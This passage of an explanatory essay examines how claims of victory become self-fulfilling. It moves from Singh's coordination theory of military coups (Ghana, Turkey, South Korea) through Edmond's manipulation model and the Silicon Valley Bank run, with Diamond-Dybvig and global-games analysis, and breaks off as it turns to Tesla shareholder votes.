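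Singh argues against comparing coups to elections, partly on statistical grounds. In a post for Good Authority, a political science site, he reported that coups were no less likely to succeed against governments that were probably popular, such as democracies and governments with fast-growing economies. This evidence is indirect, because there aren't fifty years of opinion polls for every country. His interviews are more direct. Most of the Ghanaian officers he spoke to said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers out of a pointless fight.

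He therefore describes a coup as a coordination game among officers. He models it as the "battle of the sexes", a standard game in which two people want different things but would both rather agree than end up apart.

Suppose a garrison has two commanders, one who favors the coup and one who favors the government. The pro-government commander gets 2 points if both back the government, 1 point if both back the coup, and 0 if they back opposite sides. If he thinks his colleague will join the coup with probability q, he can expect q points from joining and 2(1 − q) from staying loyal. He therefore joins if q is above two thirds, even though he would rather the coup failed.

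Now suppose that ending up on opposite sides means a firefight, which lowers his payoff by 10 points. He then joins if q is above 12/23, or about 52 percent. The more he dreads fighting other soldiers, the less his decision depends on his own politics and the more it depends on his guess about what his colleague will do. Plotters who can change that guess can therefore get him to join without changing his mind about the government.

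### How plotters "make a fact"

Singh calls changing the guess "making a fact". The plotters begin by creating doubt about who is in charge. They occupy the main station and shut down the others so nobody can contradict them. Seizing parliament buildings, bridges and airports serves the same purpose, because soldiers standing outside them look like a new government even where the site has no tactical use.

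After seizing the broadcaster, plotters announce that they have already won. Singh told On the Media, a radio program about the press, that such claims are usually premature and that their purpose is "to create self-fulfilling expectations". The claim is more convincing when a general shows his face and gives his name, because he is risking his life on the outcome and the audience infers that he expects to succeed.

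The plotters' announcement should say that the whole military supports the takeover and that any resistance is minor and futile. An officer who believes this has no reason to resist, since he would be fighting alone. The announcement should say little about why the coup is just.

An officer who doubts the announcement may still go along with it, because he knows that every other commander heard it at the same time. In an interview about Venezuela, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups*, Singh said that plotters must convince everyone "that everyone else thinks that you're going to succeed". A messenger who took the same text to each barracks in turn would not have this effect, because no commander would know what the others had been told. Plotters seize the station first because only a public channel makes their claim common knowledge.

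### The evidence from 471 coup attempts

Singh collected every coup attempt he could find from 1950 to 2000. Of the 471, 238 succeeded. He counted an attempt as successful if it displaced the government for at least a week and the new government was substantively different (definition quoted in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). Singh also spent 300 hours interviewing participants in ten Ghanaian attempts, and his book examines seven of those attempts closely.

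If coups are coordination games, senior officers should succeed more often, because their claims to speak for the army are easier to believe. Singh sorted the attempts into three groups: those by generals, those by middle-ranking officers who command fighting units, and those by soldiers and junior officers up to captain. He found that the chance of success rises with rank.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar pattern in a newer set of 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017. They sorted plotters by political position instead of rank. "Elite officers" already belonged to the political leadership, for instance as defense minister, chief of staff or junta member, and "combat officers" were outsiders. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts (about 146 of 191) and combat officers in 29 percent (about 83 of 286).

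The gap is large, but it does not show that belief causes it. In a review that shares the title of Singh's book, *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) pointed out that higher rank may simply bring more troops and weapons. Sorting by political position does not remove the problem, since a chief of staff has both credibility and an army. Singh's other statistical evidence is that coups are more likely to succeed where earlier ones did, which he attributes to officers' expectations. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, doubts this explanation because officers could easily blame past failures on incompetent plotters.

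Cases in which the stronger side lost are therefore more informative than the averages. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet security apparatus tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. They had far more force than the resistance, led by Boris Yeltsin. According to Singh, whose account Orbach summarizes, Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The plotters came to believe that their troops would not obey, and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment.

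Ideology can limit what plotters can make others believe. Orbach gives two cases from before the period Singh studies. In July 1944, German officers trying to overthrow Hitler claimed that the whole army had joined them, and many listened while his death seemed possible. Once Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even supporters began to desert, because nobody thought the soldiers would follow a coup against him. In Tokyo in February 1936, undecided officers were starting to lean toward the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Orbach concludes that belief in the leader mattered more than Singh allows. But an order from an emperor whom everyone considers divine is also an extremely effective public signal, since every officer knows the others will obey it.

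### Accra, 1966 and 1967

Two coups in Ghana within fourteen months began with the capture of Broadcasting House in Accra. On February 24, 1966, while President Kwame Nkrumah was abroad, Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka announced on air at 6 a.m. that the army and police had taken over the government. According to Nkrumah's account in Modern Ghana's *Aftermath of the February 24, 1966 Coup*, eight of the 124 men sent to seize the station had reached it. He calls the announcement premature because resistance at the presidential residence was still growing at 7 a.m.

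Nkrumah had reason to emphasize how hard his guards fought, but *Broadcasting House Accra*, a history of the building, also reports that some of them held out into the following day. Kotoka announced victory before he won.

On April 17, 1967, three junior officers tried to do the same to the council that Kotoka had helped to install. Lieutenant Samuel Arthur, who was 26, Lieutenant Moses Yeboah and Second Lieutenant Osei-Poku came from the town of Ho with men of a reconnaissance squadron, about 120 of them according to Frimpong, a retired Ghanaian general. They captured Broadcasting House, and Arthur announced that a junta had seized power and deposed the council. Then they played "Guitar Boy", a hit by the Nigerian musician Victor Uwaifo, which gave the operation its name. Yeboah shot Kotoka dead at the airport. The rebels also killed Captain Avevor, an armory quartermaster who refused to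 hand over his keys.

Arthur left the station. Many Ghanaians repeat a story, told in EAUMF's *Coup plotters Lts. Arthur and Yeboah executed at Teshie Range*, that he drove an armored car to his girlfriend's house to ask whether she had recognized his voice. Meanwhile, officers at Burma Camp, the army's headquarters, had gathered in the mess to find out what was happening, apparently expecting a new commander to come and instruct them. The story may be embellished, but the attempt certainly collapsed within hours. According to a newspaper report reproduced in GhanaWeb's *Here's a rare video of the public execution of the masterminds*, the council announced the plotters' arrest four hours after they had claimed power.

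Singh thinks the attempt came close to succeeding because the broadcast created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from opposing it. Rabinowitz finds this an odd case to choose, because by Singh's own account mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters, which suggests to her that loyalty mattered more than messaging.

Both readings fit part of the morning. The officers in the mess outranked Arthur and could call on far more soldiers, but they were waiting to find out who was in charge, and a lieutenant's radio announcement was enough to keep them waiting. It was not enough to make them obey, which would have required somebody, preferably more senior, to arrive and give orders. In 1966 a colonel whom other officers had reason to follow had made the radio announcement.

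A firing squad shot Arthur and Yeboah on May 9, three weeks after the broadcast. The public watched from a special enclosure, according to *Executions In Ghana* (1967), published the next day in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*.

### Turkey, July 2016

Part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan on July 15, 2016. Soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus and seized the state broadcaster, TRT, where a newsreader read out their statement. Rumors spread on Twitter that Erdoğan was in a plane over Germany, asking for asylum. Then he appeared on CNN Türk, a private channel, in a video call on a phone that the journalist Hande Fırat held up to the camera. He called his supporters into the streets, and many went. The Express Tribune, carrying an AFP interview with Fırat, described the call as the point when the plotters began to lose momentum.

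Orbach and Rabinowitz cite Turkey's 2016 coup attempt as evidence against Singh, because the plotters took a national broadcaster, TRT, and still lost. Singh replies that the plotters did it badly. They left CNN Türk on the air until after Erdoğan had spoken on it. Their statement was anonymous, and having a newsreader deliver it made it less credible. TRT was also a poor choice because it was not among the country's most-watched channels, as the Washington Institute noted. Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor in Istanbul, told The Japan Times (2016) that nobody seemed to listen to the statement.

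These points are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute, because when plotters seize a station and still lose, one can nearly always find something wrong with their message.

Other things went wrong that night too. According to the CDA Institute's *Vimy Paper 37* (2022), the most important reason for the failure was that the plotters had to start six hours early, after learning that Turkish intelligence was on to them. They began at around 10 p.m., when the streets were full. DW reports that a helicopter team sent after Erdoğan missed him by minutes. If it had caught him, he could not have made the phone call that put him on live television. Turkey is therefore a weak test of whether the broadcast decides a coup, but it shows how quickly a claim of victory loses its force when the supposedly deposed leader appears on air.

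### Seoul, December 2024

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a televised address. A military decree then banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control. Troops went to the Assembly building.

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber, some by climbing the fence, and all 190 voted to end martial law. People across the country watched the vote live. The soldiers began to withdraw, and at about 4:30 a.m. Yoon announced that he would comply.

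Under Singh's definition this was not a coup attempt, because Yoon already headed the government. The book does include a "self-coup", General Acheampong's 1975 purge of Ghana's junta, but Rabinowitz thinks it does not belong there. The mechanism is still recognizable. Yoon had used television to present martial law as settled, and the Assembly used it to show the country that 190 members had voted to lift it. Any officer still deciding what to do could see the vote and knew that his colleagues could too.

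The vote also changed the law, so soldiers may have left because their orders were no longer valid, whatever they thought other units would do. Some commanders had already been holding back. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he did not do so. The vote probably gave reluctant officers a reason to stop as much as it changed who they expected to win.

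### Can social media replace a broadcast?

In April 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó posted a video at dawn in which he stood in front of soldiers and armored vehicles and called on the military to change sides. Singh thought it would not work. A commander who saw the post could not tell how many other commanders had seen it, and would guess that few had, because following Guaidó's account would have marked an officer as a traitor. Even a viral post spreads far more slowly than a broadcast, "and coups happen in hours". The soldiers in the video were also too junior to impress anybody. Singh had made the general point more cautiously in 2016, saying that Twitter spreads information well but privately, and that the question was still open.

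Erdoğan's FaceTime call reached the country through a television channel, which broadcast it from Fırat's phone, so it doesn't refute the case for seizing the broadcaster. Ordinary people's social media posts challenge that case more seriously. The Turkish government first restricted social media, then eased the restrictions once it saw that the posts were helping it. Good Authority's *Tweeting Turkey* suggests that if social media keep plotters from controlling information early on, more attempts will fail, successful ones will need more committed participants beforehand, and plotters will make fewer attempts.

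None of this contradicts Singh. To make a fact, plotters must get nearly everyone to believe the same thing at once. Their opponents need only enough contrary evidence to keep officers guessing, which scattered posts can provide even though they can't create a shared belief. Orbach concludes that because neither side can now silence the other, both will have to win allies in the media early and discredit each other's news, which makes a coup more like an election campaign than Singh suggests.

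Rulers may even gain from a press they cannot fully control. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, by Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, contrasts the coups against Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and Gorbachev in 1991. The Soviet public learned of Khrushchev's removal only once it was complete, whereas partly free media let protests begin the same evening in 1991. In the paper's model, a freer press makes protests against a ruler more likely, but also makes citizens more likely to come to his rescue after a palace coup.

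### Why distortion works on people who expect it

The officers Singh describes have little time to ask whether the speaker on the radio is lying. The economist Chris Edmond proved in *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change* (2007) that distorted information can help a regime survive even when everyone knows it is distorted and allows for it.

In his model a regime has a strength, θ, that only the regime knows. Each citizen decides whether to join an uprising. A citizen who joins loses p whether or not the regime falls, and gains 1 if it does. The regime falls if the share of citizens who join, S, is greater than θ. A regime with θ below 0 falls even if nobody joins, and one with θ of 1 or more survives even if everyone does. For values in between, if everyone knew θ, the expectation of either outcome could fulfill itself, as in Merton's bank.

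Citizens do not know θ exactly. Each gets a slightly different, noisy signal of it and joins if the signal is below some cutoff. First suppose there is no distortion. A citizen whose signal is exactly at the cutoff must be undecided, so she must put the chance that the regime falls at p. A regime exactly at the tipping point, θ*, must face a crowd of exactly θ*. With bell-curve noise these two quantities always add up to 1, which gives

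θ* = 1 − p

If joining costs 0.4, regimes weaker than 0.6 fall and the rest survive.

Now let the regime pay to push everyone's signal upward by an amount a, for instance by leaning on editors or making reluctant generals stand on parade. Citizen i then sees

x(i) = θ + a + noise

Citizens cannot observe a, the amount by which a regime exaggerates its strength, but they understand why it would exaggerate. They could subtract the exaggeration if it were the same for every regime, but it varies. A regime that is sure to fall saves its money, and a very strong one has little to gain from exaggerating. A citizen with a reassuring signal therefore cannot tell whether the regime is strong or a middling one that has paid to look strong.

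She also has to guess what other people have seen, and the regime's manipulation discourages her more when signals are accurate. Suppose citizens join if their signal is below a fixed cutoff, and the regime raises the average signal from the cutoff to 0.2 above it. If the signals have a standard deviation of 0.5, the share of citizens who join falls from 50 percent to 34 percent. If the standard deviation is 0.1, it falls to about 2 percent, because nearly everyone's signal is close to the inflated average. Each citizen can work out that most others have probably seen a discouraging signal, so each has less reason to join.

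The tipping point therefore drops below 1 − p, so some regimes survive that would otherwise have fallen. Edmond stresses that the result holds only if citizens cannot coordinate perfectly. If they could pool what they knew, they would see through the exaggeration.

A later version, *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011), adds media outlets that each give some weight to the truth and some to the regime's preferred message. With enough outlets, the regime survives whenever survival is possible at all. Making outlets more truthful reduces the regime's chances in exactly the cases where adding outlets improves them, and a given percentage increase in reliability has twice the effect of the same increase in quantity. Edmond associates the radio and mass newspapers of the early twentieth century with more information that was less reliable, and social media with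 more information that is also more reliable. In his model, equal percentage increases in quantity and reliability would hurt a regime.

The model is a mathematical proof rather than a measurement of real events, and it describes a regime defending power it already has. But it answers a natural objection to the idea that one side can help itself win by making its victory seem inevitable, which is that sensible people ignore boasts from interested parties. Even if everyone who reads an anonymous leak from one side of a boardroom fight discounts it, the leak can still influence them if they don't know how much to discount it or how much their colleagues will.

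### Coups and companies

Military officers during a coup and engineers during a fight for control of an AI organization face much the same problem. They have to guess what their colleagues will do before it is safe to ask them. Singh's advice about faces and names also applies to AI organizations, and it helps explain why Nadella's public job offer was more credible than the weekend's anonymous leaks. A memo to all staff can even serve the same purpose as a broadcast.

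Unlike a company's board, coup plotters can use violence to arrest the president, shut down a television channel or shoot a man who will not hand over the keys. A board that dismisses a chief executive cannot stop him from phoning investors that evening, so neither side can expect to be the only one announcing victory. Singh's conditions for making a fact are therefore harder to meet in a company than in a country with one radio station, and a company's situation is closer to Turkey's.

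The penalty for losing is also much smaller. Arthur and Yeboah lost their lives, while the directors who lost at OpenAI gave up their seats. In the game between the two commanders, when the penalty for ending up on opposite sides was smaller, the loyal commander needed to be 67 percent confident, rather than 52 percent, before he would join a coup he disliked. By the same logic, employees should be freer than officers to act on what they want, and a prediction of victory should influence them less.

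Finally, a coup needs very few people to act. Arthur had about 120 men, a little over 1 percent of an army that Kotoka had put at ten thousand the year before, and his claim to power would have come true if the rest had stayed in their barracks. The OpenAI staff letter, by contrast, carried weight because more than 90 percent of the workforce signed it. Plotters who claim the whole army's support seem right as long as the other soldiers stay silent, so they don't have to produce names, as employees do when they say the whole company will resign.

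## Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023, and the theory of bank runs

Unlike an officer who doubts a coup announcement, a depositor who doubts her bank may lose money by waiting to learn more, because a bank pays customers in the order they ask until its cash runs out. The result can be a run, in which each person rushes to withdraw money because he or she expects others to. Economists have studied runs more closely than most other self-fulfilling predictions, and the run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 was unusually fast. SVB's customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, many of whom would follow the fight at OpenAI eight months later.

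### A quarter of the deposits in eight hours

Nearly half of US venture-backed technology and life sciences companies banked with SVB. Its deposits grew from about $45 billion in 2017 to more than $200 billion in March 2022, and it invested much of the money in long-term government bonds and mortgage securities while interest rates were low. Rates then rose from 0.25 percent to 4.5 percent by December 2022, which reduced the market value of those securities. The US central bank's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) also found that over 94 percent of the deposits were uninsured, because federal insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor.

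On Wednesday, March 8, SVB's parent company announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in new capital. In a letter to investors, quoted by the California Assembly Banking and Finance Committee (2023), the company admitted that clients were still spending cash quickly, "resulting in lower deposits than forecasted". Another bank, Silvergate, announced the same day that it was closing down. People interviewed by the inspector general's staff thought SVB should have announced completed actions instead of intentions. They also said its managers had assumed that depositors were loyal and would stay.

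On Thursday customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, about a quarter of SVB's $166 billion in deposits, according to the DFPI (2023), California's bank regulator. Examiners had thought the bank could handle an outflow of $16 billion in a day, the National Law Review reports. SVB ended Thursday with a negative cash balance of about $958 million. Customers had requested another $100 billion for Friday, bringing the two-day total to more than 85 percent of deposits. The regulator closed the bank that day.

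Some depositors were following their investors' advice. Financial History (2023), a magazine, says the decisive moment came when venture capital firms encouraged the companies they had funded to withdraw. NTD's *Federal Reserve Admits It 'Failed' in Lead up to Silicon Valley Bank* quotes the Federal Reserve's review, which describes investors and technology firms withdrawing "in a coordinated manner". That remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because the review's preface says it does not examine events after March 8 (Federal Reserve, 2023). "Coordinated" could mean that investors agreed on a plan, or only that many of them gave the same sensible advice on the same day.

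The run did not require anyone to want SVB to fail. An investor who tells ten companies to move their money is protecting them, but their managers also learn from the advice that others are leaving. The advice therefore worked as a bandwagon signal, whether or not the investor meant it as one. The official accounts give no sign that anyone deliberately made the bank's failure seem inevitable.

### What Twitter added

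Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, tested whether talk on Twitter made the damage worse. According to Fortune, they used roughly 5.4 million tweets about publicly traded banks, posted between the start of 2023 and March 14. They compared how much people tweeted about each bank before the run with how far its shares fell during the run.

The third of banks with the most Twitter exposure lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value. Neither uninsured deposits nor the fall in the market value of the banks' assets explained the difference. The more exposed banks also lost more uninsured deposits in the first quarter. *Social media as a Bank Run Catalyst* also reports that heavier conversation about a bank predicted share losses hour by hour, more strongly at banks already vulnerable to a run. Cookson and Schiller (2023), two members of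 the team, wrote in *The economists who studied the tweets that predated the SVB bank run* that investors' conversations about SVB spiked before it collapsed.

The team measured banks' exposure to Twitter before the run, so the run cannot have caused it. Private conversation is harder to rule out as a cause, because banks with a large following on Twitter probably also have customers who know one another and talk in group chats and by phone. Controlling for balance sheets does not remove this problem. Much of the evidence also concerns shareholders, who can sell for other reasons, whereas the run was by depositors. The study makes a good case that public talk did more harm to weak banks than to strong ones, but its evidence is not enough to determine how many of SVB's customers withdrew because of a tweet.

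### Diamond and Dybvig's bank

The standard model of a bank run comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983). Diamond works through the model with small numbers in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007).

One hundred people have $1 each. They can put it into a project that returns $1 if they stop early and $2 if they wait. A quarter of them will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who. A bank can pool the money and offer each depositor a choice of $1.28 early or $1.813 late. The average payout falls from $1.75 to $1.68, but sufficiently cautious people prefer the bank's offer because it pays them more if they need the money early.

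If only the 25 who need cash withdraw, the bank sells $32 of its assets to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which gives the other 75 depositors $1.813 each. They have no reason to withdraw early for $1.28. But if a larger share f withdraws early, each person who waits receives

2 × (1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f)

and this falls quickly as f rises.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Assets the bank must sell | Left for each depositor who waits |
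|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32.00 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $51.20 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $71.68 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $72.96 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $89.60 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | All of them | Nothing |

The payment for waiting drops below $1.28 once f passes 56.25 percent. A depositor who expects a larger share than that to withdraw should withdraw too, even if she does not need the money and knows that the bank's investments are sound. Two forecasts are therefore self-fulfilling, one that 25 people will withdraw and one that all 100 will.

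The bank is also an extreme case of the test from Granovetter's model, in which a claim that a given share of people will act sustains itself only if at least that share acts on believing it. Here the 25 percent of depositors who already need their money withdraw whatever the claim, and the rest withdraw only if they believe that more than 56.25 percent will. A rumor that half the depositors are leaving therefore causes no extra withdrawals, while a rumor that 60 percent are leaving leads everyone to withdraw.

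Diamond concludes that a run on a bank everyone trusts has to start with something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. A newspaper story could start one even if many readers knew it was wrong, because they might expect others to act on it. He suggests that a bank is safer if its depositors are too varied for any single news source to reach most of them. For the same reason, he recommends a large lobby, so that the queue never reaches the street. SVB's depositors were much less varied, since so many of them shared the same investors and read the same posts.

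Critics object that the model makes runs look more natural than they are. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, quotes the economists Gary Gorton and Andrew Winton, who wrote that "Panics simply are not a feature of most economies that have banks." They think theorists generalized from American history. The model can't resolve this objection, because it shows that a run is possible but gives no way to predict when one will happen.

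### A model with only one outcome

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argue in *Global Games* (2000) that either of two forecasts can fulfill itself in the model only because economists assume, for convenience, that everyone knows exactly how strong the bank is and is certain of what everyone else will do. A global game, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme devised in 1993, drops the first assumption. Each player gets a slightly different, noisy signal of the facts, and this is often enough to leave a single outcome.

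The version that fits contests for control is Edmond's model of an uprising with the propaganda removed. A regime again falls if the share of people who attack it reaches its strength, θ. The regime can be a bank, in which case attacking means withdrawing. Anyone who joins a successful attack gains g, anyone who joins a failed one loses l, and anyone who stays out gets nothing. Each person sees θ with a little private noise, and there is no public information.

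As in Edmond's model, people attack if their signal is below some cutoff, and a regime at the tipping point, θ*, faces an attack of exactly θ*. The person whose signal is at the cutoff must be undecided, so her expected gain equals her expected loss. If P is the chance she gives the regime of falling, then gP = l(1 − P), which means

P = l/(g + l)

The people attacking are those with lower signals than hers. Her own signal tells her roughly how strong the regime is, but nothing about whether she is gloomier or more hopeful than other people. She may have the lowest signal in the country or the highest. Every share of attackers from 0 to 100 percent is therefore equally likely as far as she knows. The regime falls if that share is at least θ*, and the chance of this is 1 − θ*. Setting the two expressions for P equal gives

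θ* = 1 − l/(g + l)

This is Edmond's 1 − p, where p = l/(g + l). If attackers lose three times as much when an attack fails as they gain when it succeeds, θ* is 0.25, and a regime falls only if a quarter of the population is enough to bring it down. If the gain is three times the loss, θ* is 0.75.

Morris and Shin stress that every regime with a strength θ between 0 and θ* falls, although it would have survived if everybody had stayed at home. People can still drag each other into an outcome that all of them dislike, but when that happens now depends on payoffs and the regime's strength, not on changes of mood. In this version, a prediction of victory that carries no information about θ cannot tip people into a different outcome, because each value of θ has only one.

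The formula also shows why uninsured depositors are so easily frightened. A company that moves its money out of a sound bank loses a little interest and an afternoon, but one whose money is stuck in a failed bank may miss payroll. If the gain from getting out is 19 times the loss from a needless withdrawal, θ* is 0.95, and only a bank that could survive losing 95 percent of its deposits is safe. Real banks fit the formula imperfectly, because once a bank has run out of money, each extra person in the queue reduces what the others get. Morris and Shin cite Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner, who showed that there can still be a single cutoff in this case, at least for one kind of noise.

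### How public news brings back several outcomes

Suppose everyone also sees the same public estimate of θ, such as a credit rating or a front-page story. If it is much more accurate than their private signals, they all rely on it and know that the others do too. The person at the cutoff can then guess fairly well what the others think, so she no longer treats every share of attackers as equally likely. She does whatever she expects the others to do, whether that is attacking or holding back.

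The precision of a signal is 1 divided by its variance. Call the precision of private signals β and the precision of public information α. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, state that there is only one outcome, whatever the public information happens to be, if and only if

β ≥ α²/(2π)

For there to be a single outcome, the standard deviation of the private noise must be no more than about 2.5 times the square of the standard deviation of the public noise. Because of the square, if public news becomes twice as accurate, private signals must become four times as accurate to keep a single outcome. Guimarães and Morris (2005), in *Regime Change Global Games with Heterogeneous Players and Continuous Actions*, trace this condition to a 1999 draft of Morris and Shin's *Coordination risk and the price of debt* (2001), which deals with creditors who may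 all call in their loans because each fears that the others will.

Take a case in which g equals l, the public estimate of the regime's strength is 0.5, and its standard deviation is 0.2. With private noise of 0.1 the condition just holds, and the only cutoff is 0.5. With private noise of 0.2 it fails. The regime then falls at almost any strength up to 0.993 if people expect an attack, and survives at almost any strength above 0.007 if they do not. (There is a third solution at 0.5, but it is unstable.)

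Even where only one outcome is possible, public news has more influence than its accuracy justifies, because people also learn from it what others have heard. Morris and Shin call this the "publicity multiplier". In their example of firms deciding whether to invest, if public and private signals both have a standard deviation of 1, offsetting bad public news can take nearly twice as much good private news as its accuracy alone would warrant. As indirect evidence, they cite Michael Chwe's study of Super Bowl advertising. Super Bowl advertisers pay an unusually high price per viewer, and they tend to sell products that people want more if others have them too, such as computers or beer, rather than products like batteries.

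People in a crisis also watch each other, which further weakens the case for a single outcome. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, show that if everyone sees a noisy count of how many people are attacking, better private information makes the count more accurate, so several outcomes become possible again when private information is very good. They get a similar result when a few randomly chosen people tell everybody what they know on a talk show, which is much like founders posting about their bank for a day.

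A defender's own moves can also become public news. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a policymaker who can take a step that makes attacking less attractive, but people draw conclusions from her taking it. When private information is fairly poor, this signalling helps a strong policymaker and hurts a weak one. SVB's plan to raise $2 billion would have made the bank safer, but every depositor learned from it on the same afternoon that the bank needed the money.

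Surviving an attack is also evidence that a regime is strong. In a model by Angeletos and colleagues, people can attack repeatedly, and after a failed attack everyone knows that the regime is stronger than the level below which it would have fallen. A second attack becomes possible only after people have learned enough to doubt the regime's strength again, so quiet periods alternate with periods in which a sudden attack may or may not come.

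### Runs in the laboratory

Researchers can be certain that a bank is sound in an experiment, but not in a real run. In an experiment Rod Garratt and Todd Keister published in 2009, volunteers chose whether to leave money in an imaginary bank. Runs were rare when the volunteers knew how many depositors would be forced to withdraw, but frequent when that number was random. People were also more likely to withdraw if they had several chances instead of one.

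Jasmina Arifovic and Janet Hua Jiang came closest to testing a prediction of victory. They showed volunteers a public forecast that many, or few, depositors would withdraw, and told them it was random. The forecast changed behavior when it was hard to guess what the others would do. It had little effect when waiting was more profitable even if many people withdrew, or was more profitable only if nearly everyone stayed. This supports the idea that a groundless public claim can start a run, but only when people are unsure what others will do.

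Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested global games in 2004 by giving some groups exact public information about θ and others noisy private signals. The theory allows for several outcomes with public information but only one with private signals. Most volunteers in both kinds of group used a cutoff, and public information did not make the results noticeably harder to predict. However, volunteers in experiments play for small sums in small groups, and unlike a bank's depositors, they don't get calls telling them that everyone else is leaving.

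### Insurance, suspension and emergency loans

Governments and banks have three main remedies for runs, and each changes a different part of the model.

Diamond's bank pays $1.813 to depositors who wait. If government deposit insurance guarantees that sum however many people withdraw, nobody gains by leaving early. In the regime-change formula, g falls to zero, so θ* does too, and the only banks that fail are those that would fail without a run. A private insurer might fail in a general panic, but a government can raise taxes. The law also commits the government in advance, so depositors don't have to guess whether it will act. Diamond warns that insured depositors stop caring what their bank does with the money, which leaves regulators to watch it.

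Suspending withdrawals limits how many depositors can take their money out. If Diamond's bank stops paying after 25 withdrawals, the other 75 depositors are sure of their $1.813 and have no reason to queue. If depositors believe the bank will do this, it may never have to. But the bank has to know how many people really need their money. If 35 do and the limit is 25, ten of them go without. American banks regularly suspended withdrawals before deposit insurance existed.

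A lender of last resort, usually the central bank, lends to a bank so that it can pay depositors without selling assets early. Diamond discusses such loans but doesn't work out an example, so this one uses his figures. Suppose 70 of 100 depositors withdraw a total of $89.60. The bank sells $32 of assets as planned and borrows the other $57.60 at no interest. Its remaining assets grow to $136, which leaves $78.40 after it repays the loan, or $2.61 for each of the 30 depositors who waited. At 100 percent interest, the same return the assets earn over that time, each would get 69 cents, just as they would if the bank had sold assets instead of borrowing. The loan can therefore stop a run only if its interest rate is low enough and depositors expect the bank to receive it. Diamond notes that Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the extent of the Great Depression on the Federal Reserve's failure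 to lend.

SVB had little of this protection in the week it failed, because insurance covered less than 6 percent of its deposits. On Sunday, March 12, two days after closing SVB, regulators seized Signature Bank of New York and guaranteed all deposits at both banks, PBS reported. The Federal Reserve also began a new emergency program to lend to banks for up to a year. The program had about $74 billion in loans outstanding on April 19, according to the GAO (2023), the US Congress's audit office.

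### Panic or insolvency?

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the bank is sound and fails only because depositors run. In the other traditional account, depositors run because they are the first to learn that the bank is already insolvent. The regime-change model includes both cases, as different ranges of the bank's strength, θ. A bank with θ below 0 fails whatever its depositors do, while one with θ between 0 and θ* fails only because they withdraw their money.

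SVB was certainly unhealthy before the run, so a rumor alone did not bring it down. At the end of 2022, it held securities that had cost $91.3 billion and were worth $76.2 billion (House Financial Services Committee, 2023). Because SVB intended to keep them until they matured, its accounts did not deduct the loss of about $15 billion from its capital of $15.5 billion. Deducting the loss would have left almost no capital. The inspector general blames managers who in 2022 removed the bank's protection against rising interest rates, and the Federal Reserve (2023) blames both the managers and its own supervisors.

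The federal insurance fund's loss also suggests that the bank had a shortfall on March 8. Regulators first put the loss at about $20 billion and then, in May 2023, at $16.1 billion. But that figure reflects what the assets were worth after the bank collapsed, so it probably overstates the March 8 shortfall.

But losses on those securities had been building throughout 2022, and the bank's filings disclosed them. Depositors tried to withdraw $142 billion only in the two days after an announcement that they all saw at once. Government bonds also pay in full if held to maturity, and SVB might have earned enough to recover if its customers had kept their money there at low interest for some years. If they were going to withdraw it, the bank had to sell at a loss. Examining SVB's books therefore could not have settled whether it was solvent, because that depended partly on what its depositors expected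 each other to do.

The evidence therefore fits Morris and Shin's account best. SVB was weak enough for a run to destroy it, its uninsured depositors had much to gain and very little to lose by withdrawing, and a public announcement let each of them guess what the others would do. Their account would also lead us to expect Cookson and colleagues' finding that Twitter talk hurt weak banks most, and the run that soon hit First Republic, where 67.7 percent of deposits were uninsured, the second-highest share among California's five largest banks. None of this proves that SVB could have survived a calmer week. It had almost no capital left at market prices, so it may have been only a matter of time before other news set off the same run.

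## Shareholder votes: Tesla in 2024 and 2025, and the rule against claiming victory early

Predictions of victory should influence shareholder votes less than predictions of a bank run influence depositors. A shareholder who votes for the losing side keeps the same shares as everyone else, while a depositor who misjudges a run can lose her money. Even so, American securities regulators have warned against early claims of victory for decades. In June 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed victory about two hours before most of the voting closed.

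### How a proxy fight runs

Few shareholders of a large company attend its annual meeting. Most vote by proxy, meaning they authorize someone else to cast their votes as they instruct. In a proxy fight, rival sides compete for these instructions, usually because an investor wants to replace some of the directors.

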